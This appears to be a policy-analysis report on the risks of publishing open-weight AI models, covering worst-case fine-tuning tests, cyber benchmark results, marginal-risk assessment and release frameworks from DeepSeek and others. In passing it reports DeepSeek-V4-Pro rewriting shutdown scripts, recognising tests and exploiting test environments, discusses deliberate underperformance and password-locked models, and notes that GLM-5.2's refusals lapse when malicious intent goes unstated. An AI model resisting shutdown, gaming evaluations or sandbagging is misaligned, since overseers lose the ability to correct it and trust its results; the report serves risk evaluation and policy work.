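Concordia AI reached V4-Pro only through an API. It could switch guardrails on and off and vary the prompts, but it did not modify the weights, whereas Wallace and colleagues did modify those of gpt-oss. Its results are therefore a lower bound on W for an attacker with almost no budget. They don't measure how good V4-Pro could become at biology or hacking after determined fine-tuning, and the few groups able to retrain a model this large might improve it considerably.

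### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is backed by the Chinese state, tests many models against the same thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning. Models that have crossed neither are in the green zone.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

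Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, concentrates on five areas and uses more complex cyberattack scenarios. It also looks at how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools, and tests several countermeasures.

The laboratory's method jointly considers where a model operates, who might misuse it and what it can do. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer control the first two, so a green rating that relied on either would not apply to the downloaded model.

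Ratings like these also go out of date quickly. Seventeen months after the laboratory found every model below its yellow line for cyberattacks, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro broke through an entire simulated company network in a British test.

### How much a clean result proves

The simplest reason for a clean result is that the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose that 2 per cent of the modifications an attacker might choose would make a model dangerous, and that the testers try n of them at random. The chance that they miss every dangerous one is

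(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

This is about 45 per cent for 40 tries, the number of configurations that Hossain and colleagues ran for each fine-tuning method. Real testers don't choose at random, so a skilled team should do better, but so should a skilled attacker. Other people's attacks have repeatedly shown that developers of defences overestimated how long their models would resist.

A test that finds little danger is more convincing if extra effort to increase the danger no longer changes the result. Wallace and colleagues tried several further ways to make gpt-oss better at hacking, and none raised its score by more than four points. This suggests they were near the limit of their methods, though someone with better methods might get further.

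Testers can also check their methods on a model they know has a hidden ability. Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. A team that can't recover the hidden ability without the password should be cautious about declaring other models safe.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Concordia AI found frequent signs of this on its shutdown tests and on one of its tests of misaligned behaviour, and warns readers to interpret those results carefully. V4-Pro might rewrite shutdown scripts more or less often in real use than in an obvious test. It also sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem as intended, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

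This problem is less serious in tests for misuse than in tests for loss of control. A model that recognises a test of hacking skill might deliberately do badly, but testers can do what an attacker would and train it to do its best. This training doesn't help testers find out whether the model would resist shutdown on its own initiative, because it changes the behaviour they are trying to observe.

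Even a thorough test becomes less reassuring as tampering gets cheaper. At the rates estimated earlier, work that cost OpenAI's simulated attacker $1 million would cost about $364,000 three years later with better hardware alone, and $13,500 with better algorithms as well. A developer who wants a result to hold for three years should test with a much larger budget than today's attackers have.

The calculation covers only attacks that were already possible when the model came out. Later inventions, such as better software for running agents, can raise W in ways that testing could not have revealed at the time, whatever the budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that assessing open weights requires malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

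### Testing in proportion

A programme like OpenAI's is too expensive to run for every model, and most models don't need one. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out how a regulator could decide how much testing to require. Several of them work for the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate.

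Under that principle, a test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it provides useful information about the risk, and necessary if no easier test would provide as much. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit, given the developer's size and how the developer distributes the model.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones only when the results are worrying or unclear. In cybersecurity, testers could begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to carry out a real attack. If the model passes, testers could move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, and then to CyberGym, which covers the most flaws and is the most expensive of the three.

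Testers should remove an open-weight model's refusals before the first screening test. Otherwise a capable model could fail by refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did on the questions about biological threats, and never reach the harder tests. Removing refusals takes few resources. Fine-tuning takes more, so it can wait for models that do well without their refusals.

Mougan and colleagues also list open availability among the early signs that a model may need closer testing. The publisher of open weights has to find problems before launch, so it is reasonable to ask for more advance testing than for an equally capable hosted model, even though critics of regulation could object that this penalises openness.

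Proportion is also necessary because there are so many derivatives. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning thousands of models in order to test them would take a great deal of computing power. Thorough tests of the main base models would cover much of the ground. If it costs b to turn a base model θ into a derivative θ′, then

W(θ′, B − b) ≤ W(θ, B)

because anyone with a budget of B could make the derivative and spend the rest on modifying it further. The test of the base model has to allow for work that attackers get free, however. Someone who downloads a derivative with specialist training that cost $50,000 still has their whole budget left.

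Few developers test this way. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They compared the developers' testing with four approaches they propose for open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

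## How much danger an open release adds

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss estimated how dangerous the model could become in an attacker's hands. Some of that danger already existed, because the attacker could have used another model or worked without one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore focuses on marginal risk, the extra risk to society from open models compared with existing technology, closed models or another reference point. By this measure, a model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds almost no risk, even if its answers look alarming.

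### Phishing in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps they adapted from computer security. One risk that can be assessed this way is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or money.

1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. A small gang writing to company accountants has different resources from an intelligence agency.
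2. Establish the risk without open models. Criminals were sending convincing phishing emails long before language models could write them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out many phishing messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A persuasive email from an open model is not enough. The emails would have to get past the filters and fool more people, or cost the gang less to produce.
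5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They might train better filters, perhaps with the same open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly criminals will adopt the models and how fast running costs will fall.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. For instance, a 2023 study of phishing aimed at particular people did not cover existing defences, evidence of marginal risk or its own uncertainties. An incomplete study may still be sound, but it can't by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

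The fourth step depends heavily on the baseline, the situation a researcher compares the release with. For a baseline b,

marginal risk = R(release) − R(b)

where R is the expected harm in each situation. Suppose that criminals would carry out 145 successful frauds a month once a new open model was available. The other numbers in this table are imaginary too.

| What criminals have without the new model | Frauds a month | Marginal risk of the release |
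|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100 | 45 |
| Web search and earlier open models | 130 | 15 |
| Web search, earlier open models and closed models | 140 | 5 |

Two people who put the added danger at 45 and at 5 may agree about every fact. The last row is the most relevant to a decision about a single release, because the developer can't withdraw the search engines or the older models. However, a series of releases that each add 5 can still add up to a lot. If a competitor would publish an equally good model three months later, this release makes the extra harm start three months earlier and adds 15 frauds in total.

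Comparing an open model with closed ones also requires accounting for the limits of closed models' guardrails. They probably do little against phishing, because a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks innocent. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about finding software flaws, where a provider that can see every request may still be unable to tell a security team from a criminal.

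### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a delay:

L = t − T(s)

Here s is the open model's score, T(s) is the date on which a closed model first reached that score, and t is the date of the comparison. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated L from a general index of ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model Anthropic released at the start of September. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate is hard to interpret without its date.

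Other estimates cover different skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests by the British government, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports separate tests by the American government. The research group Epoch AI tracks general ability, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, one of its researchers, covers only hacking. *The state of open source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete.

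| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
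| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Leading open models | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models lag most at hacking, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. AISI's two estimates differ by almost three months, and it trusts the one from simulated networks less because it has only a few such networks.

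The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only models that the public could use. AISI's December comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with the restricted Mythos 5 implies a lag of about five months when Kimi's weights came out. Moonshot's filtering of security data may also have widened the gap in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the earlier Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is only a hypothesis, but it would make sense if the models it was trained to imitate refused to produce the relevant outputs.

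A lag in months also says little about the difference in ability. If the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every D months, they can handle tasks longer than the open models' by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, imply that closed models are ahead of open ones in ability by a factor of 1.74. With the same lag and a doubling time of three months, the factor would be about 2.8. So if closed models start to improve faster, open models can fall further behind in ability even if the lag in months stays the same.

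The gap clearly narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025 to the four to seven months it found in July 2026. By December, AISI judged that the gap had stayed roughly the same. Even so, the hacking ability that anyone can download has kept rising.

### The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. Its main hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score rises as the model progresses from causing a crash towards running arbitrary code. A second test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

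| Model | ExploitBench | Hardest CTF-Archive puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off the service-side guardrails of the three American models for this comparison. That is the right way to compare ability, but it understates how useful GLM-5.2 is to a criminal. A criminal would normally face those guardrails on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and could not get Mythos Preview at all.

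GLM-5.2's refusals apparently depend more on the user's stated intentions than on the work itself, and a criminal can leave those intentions out. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that lacked such a purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI also recorded no refusals when it gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

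AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a compiled program works, but the testers got it to comply by asking again.

AISI also tried both models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking.

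The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A low price partly makes up for lower ability when an attacker can afford many attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported a slightly lower figure two weeks earlier, as scores vary between test runs. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

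On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone, whereas the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

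The security company Irregular got similar results in a private test, which it ran on its own installation of Kimi K3 and describes in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open-weight or not, could solve one. Kimi K3 found no verified flaws when Irregular tested it on real software. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 and similar models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack security knowledge.

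### What people have done with open models

These tests show what a model can do in a laboratory. They don't measure how often people use open models to cause harm, and the evidence on that varies widely between kinds of harm.

The evidence that open release adds danger is strongest for sexual images. Casper and colleagues found that modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues examined fake sexual images of real people, which individuals often make of people they know. People had already made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made this easier for people with no technical skill, and somebody can fine-tune one to depict a particular person. The developer of a closed image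 generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily remove its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk considerable. Their evidence includes real victims and a comparison with the older tools.

Fraud is harder to assess. ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an item from a news aggregator, reported that jailbreaks for GLM-5.2 were circulating on Russian-language hacker forums within days of its release. The survey by 10a Labs found software for fraud and other purposes built on uncensored models. These findings are evidence of interest and preparation, but they don't establish how much money anyone stole or whether the same people would have done just as well with a closed chatbot.

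The evidence that open models could aid cybercrime comes mostly from researchers' demonstrations rather than documented crimes. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models for this. The models have improved greatly since then. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the source code but not yet delivered to users. A fix reveals where the flaw was, so anyone who reads it in time can attack people who are still waiting for the update.

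In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call this a controlled test and say Firefox has over 200 million users. One of the exploits could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website, with no further action by the victim. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker would still have to build the site and get people to visit it.

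Lambert also compares what has happened with earlier forecasts. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. Anthropic warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe effects. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model at Mythos's level, which fits Barry's estimate reasonably well. In the autumn he argued that the release of GLM-5.3 had changed little, and that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine.

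Soon afterwards, a wave of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, including GitLab, which people called Black October. Lambert saw it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and largely kept to the earlier view while admitting to being nervous about it. The wave is poor evidence about open weights in particular, because a disclosed flaw isn't an attack and people looking for flaws could also use closed models. The most dramatic forecasts look too pessimistic so far, but the period is short, and a victim who discovers a break-in can rarely tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

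The evidence on biology consists mostly of tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, which used much weaker models than today's and found that they gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting information for a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker still has to do the laboratory work. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models but more than other Chinese ones. The test did not check whether the answers were correct. So there is good evidence that open models will discuss dangerous biology and increasing evidence that they are competent at it, but much less evidence about whether they would help somebody complete an attack.

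A lack of biological attacks is not very reassuring either. If open models created a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, three years would pass without one about 97 per cent of the time. Developers have to rely on tests and argument to judge the risk of such rare disasters, because better evidence might not arrive until one happens.

### Does size protect?

A very large model might be too expensive for most criminals to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits, or half a byte, each, they need

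2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so just storing them takes 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. It uses only 104 billion parameters, about 4 per cent of the total, for each token. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

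Few people own 18 such processors, but many companies rent them out. Kapoor and colleagues report that one cloud company charged $1.80 an hour for an 80-gigabyte processor in February 2024. At that price, 18 would cost about $32 an hour, or under $800 a day. Setting up the model across them takes skill, and a cloud company might ask who the customer is. Irregular ran Kimi K3 itself, but it is a security company with more expertise than most gangs.

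Many users don't have to set up anything, because hosting services run open-weight models and charge by the token, so a long attack with a model the size of V4-Pro can cost about a dollar. These services weaken the claim that nobody can monitor open models, since a host knows which models its customers use. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts on monitoring and moderation, though a customer with bad intentions would presumably look for a host that doesn't do either.

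A model's size makes it harder to modify than to run, because fine-tuning takes more memory and expertise. This protects against misuse only if the attacker needs to modify the model, and the government tests suggest that a hacker could use Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro without modification.

Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards are a year or less behind the best models. If that holds for hacking, an ordinary gaming computer could run a model about as capable as Kimi K3 by the summer of 2027. It may take longer, because general tests don't show how well a small model would keep track of a long attack. Hardware is hardly a barrier to generating abuse imagery, since many well-known image generators were small enough to run on an iPhone or a MacBook by early 2024.

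The largest models are therefore too big for a teenager to run on a laptop, at least for a while. Running them would be a modest expense for an organised gang and no obstacle for a government.

### What defenders gain

Security teams can use the same models to find flaws before criminals do. By running an open model themselves, they keep private code and records of an attack in-house. A closed model may also refuse to write an exploit that a defender needs to test a fix.

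eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes two trials by security companies. Semgrep tested whether models could find a common flaw in web applications, where changing a number in a request gives access to someone else's records. It used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R, counted here in flaws instead of documents:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a tool with a precision of 30 per cent and a recall of 56 per cent would have an F1 score of about 39 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, while two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 and 28 per cent. Semgrep's own system, which puts models into a workflow designed for the task, scored between 53 and 61 per cent. In the other trial, by Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security investigation problems, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's own software solved 35.

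These results are good evidence that an open model can do useful defensive work. They also suggest that well-designed software around the model matters at least as much as the choice of model, and an established security company is better placed to build it than most criminals. In practice, Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 in its own defence, according to The Next Web. SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders.

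Who benefits first depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose they get a closed model of similar ability G months before the open release. They need F months to find and fix a flaw, and their users take another U months to install the fix. Attackers need E months after the release to find the flaw and exploit it. Users are then exposed for

(F + U) − (G + E)

months, or not at all if the result is negative. Take a gap of four months, one month to find and fix the flaw, and half a month for the attackers. A browser that updates itself within two weeks is safe, with three months to spare. A hospital system that takes six months to update is exposed for two and a half months.

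The calculation assumes that defenders have the closed model. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so volunteers who maintain a small piece of software may get nothing comparable until an open model is released, when attackers get it too. G is then zero for them, though without the open release they might have had no such model. Lambert sees open models as providing balance between attack and defence for reasons like this.

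A developer can lengthen G a little by giving defenders early access. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access first (Axios, *A chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws, but too short for most organisations to install the fixes.

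In the Firefox test, early access to a model would not have helped much, because the published fix itself revealed the flaw. In such cases, attackers benefit first unless the developer delivers the update almost as soon as the fix becomes public. Old equipment is even more exposed when its manufacturer no longer issues updates, because U never ends.

Defenders gain much less from open models against abuse imagery. A woman whose classmate has made a fake picture of her has no software flaw to fix and no use for an image generator. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the general models from spreading. They recommend acting against versions tailored to this abuse and against the distribution of the images. The nonprofit Stop NCII already coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms.

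## How developers decide what to release

After estimating how dangerous a model could become and how much its release would add to the risk, a developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They tried to do so in their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, and DeepSeek published its own policy soon afterwards.

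### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website on 3 December 2026. The document was no longer there a day later, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which is based on copies that users had saved. It is unclear why the document disappeared, so the published version may not be final.

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying powerful decision-makers. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

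In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. It asks the second question because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, a distinction reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

The answer to the third question depends on how people will access the model. DeepSeek therefore approves hosting and weight release separately, and can approve a model for use on its servers but not for download. If it plans to publish a model, it tests that model without the guardrails it applies on its own service.

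DeepSeek then compares the model with two sets of rivals, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models. If C is the new model's ability in one risk area, O is that of the best open-weight model and F is that of the best closed one, the tiers are

L1: C < O

L2: O ≤ C < F

L3: C ≥ F

The fullest account of the conditions comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

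| Tier | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; a guardrail-free test; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | A red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety, recorded internally; approval by the ethics committee |

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts.

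DeepSeek sets the tier for each area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking. These imaginary scores show why:

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 62 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 38 | L1 |

The new model scores about 53 on average, just above the best open model's 51 and far below the best closed model's 68. An overall ranking would make it look like a modest improvement on what people can already download. But it is also the most manipulative model in the world, so DeepSeek could not publish the weights without showing a margin of safety.

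Real cases will be less clear-cut. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Experts could therefore presumably disagree about whether a two-point difference between models matters.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026)). Removing the ability is the hardest option. Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model could still write most of the exploits in the company's test.

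Some of the safeguards on DeepSeek's list are weak. 程 reports that the company lists its licences and acceptable-use terms as safeguards for open weights. Its usual licence, the MIT License, lets people use the weights for anything. Separate terms could forbid weapons work, but people who want to do that work are the least likely to follow them.

### What a red line is

For L2 and L3 models, the decision whether to release depends on the red-line analysis. DeepSeek bases this analysis on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, as they do in the laboratory's own tests. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line is supposed to strengthen its safeguards before the model gets near the red line.

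There are five sets of red lines, for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Framework 2.0 defines the risks along three dimensions:

- the deployment environment, which is where the model runs and who oversees it;
- the threat source, which is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, from a criminal to a fault in the model itself;
- the enabling capability, which is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

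A model that can find flaws in a power station's software poses a fairly small danger if it is available only through a monitored service, to engineers whose identities have been verified. If the model can be downloaded, an extortion gang can get it too. Its capability is the same in both cases, but the first two dimensions are different.

For the third dimension, Tse and colleagues advise developers to focus most on bottleneck capabilities, which determine whether an attack is possible. A gang that already writes convincing emails gains little from a model that writes better ones. But if the gang has never managed to move from one hacked computer to the rest of a network, a model that can do that removes its main obstacle.

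DeepSeek's tiers shift whenever another company releases a better model, while red lines are fixed. When OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss, it first applied a fixed threshold and then considered how much the release would advance open models. DeepSeek first compares its model with others and checks the red lines only if the model reaches L2.

The order matters for a model in L1, which needs no red-line analysis under DeepSeek's rules. If the best open model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker one may have crossed it too. The ordinary assessment might catch the problem, and DeepSeek could reply that the weaker model adds no risk because an attacker would use the stronger one.

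That reply holds only if attackers care about nothing but a model's ability. V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 in the British government's simulated network attack, but cost a small fraction as much to run. A weaker model can add substantial risk if it is cheap, small or easy to modify, and a tier based on ability alone does not account for this.

Judging by Concordia AI's assessment, V4-Pro would probably have been an L1 model, although it often rewrote its shutdown scripts when it ran without guardrails. DeepSeek should find such behavior when it asks its second question, about what a model tends to do, but the tiers don't specify a response.

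### A lower threshold for open models

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a companion to Framework 2.0. Many protocols in Framework 2.0 rely on the developer being able to restrict access to the model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues went through the stages of risk management, identified the protocols that fail once the weights are public, and proposed replacements.

They kept the three dimensions and added a fourth, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For example, screening DNA orders makes a biological attack harder, and faster software updates make hacking harder. A release crosses the threshold when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb.

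Their most important claim is that an open-weight model should reach the danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the four factors together and give no formula, but a simple one shows the logic. Let c be the model's dangerous ability, u the share of attempted misuse that nobody blocks, and R the amount of harm society can absorb. The release is acceptable if

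c × u ≤ R

so the highest acceptable ability is R/u. Suppose R is 20. A provider that blocks three quarters of the misuse of its closed model has a u of 0.25, and can offer a model with an ability of up to 80. For a downloaded model u might be 0.8, because some attackers lack the skill or the hardware to use it. The limit is then 25.

The threshold for the open model rises if society gets better at defending itself. With an R of 28, it would be 35. Open release can help by giving defenders the same model as attackers. Tse and colleagues think thresholds might rise over time as outsiders find and report problems, but only if defences improve faster than the models and attackers' access to them.

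The difference also depends on how much misuse the closed provider's guardrails stop. If they stop only 40 per cent, u is 0.6 and the limit for the closed model falls to about 33, not much above the limit for the open one. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is less clear in practice, since customers can sometimes use a closed model's fine-tuning service to override its safeguards. This is a reason to be stricter with closed models, but it does not make the open one safer.

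Resilience is the hardest of the four factors to apply. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. A company can offer a hosted model in some countries and not others, but a model released for download reaches all of them. A developer would probably have to base R on the least prepared society, which would rule out a great many models.

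### Who could misuse it

The value of u depends on who the attackers are. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to those of the model's developer.

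Ordinary users can download versions of a model that a professional team has altered. A developer that wants to know what ordinary users could do with its model therefore has to test what the model can do after such a team has altered it.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
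|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, or host the model while assessing whether to publish |
| Red | Past a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

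The yellow zone changed most between the two frameworks. In Framework 2.0, a developer with a yellow-zone model can check customers' identities, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and oversee where people deploy it. None of these measures works on a model that people have downloaded, so the main safeguard left is its safety training. Tse and colleagues also warn that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

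Access to a yellow-zone model should therefore stay restricted in some form until there is evidence that the model belongs in the green zone. DeepSeek is more permissive with its middle tier, L2. It has to consider a staged release for an L2 model, but the committee can approve full publication immediately.

The zones also differ from the tiers because they measure how close a model is to a red line, not how it compares with other models. A new model could be the best in the world at persuasion but far from any red line, which would make it L3 and possibly green. A model slightly weaker than a disastrous rival would be L1 and red, and this case should worry people more.

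If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot suspend it. Tse and colleagues say only that the response must come from the wider ecosystem, such as the platforms that host copies.

The two documents differ on loss of control. Tse and colleagues use Framework 2.0's red lines for it but leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. DeepSeek treats it as one of its four main areas. The evidence is indeed lacking, but there is still an argument for including loss of control on the list, because a company could switch off a hosted model that started to resist its operators, while nobody could switch off every copy of a downloaded one.

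### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access to a model gradually and publishes the weights last, if at all. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, explaining that people could use the model's abilities for harm as well as good. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access and opened the API, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

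The weights became public in October, about two months after the announcement instead of the planned two weeks. The delay gave defenders more time to prepare, but not enough for organisations that are slow to install updates.

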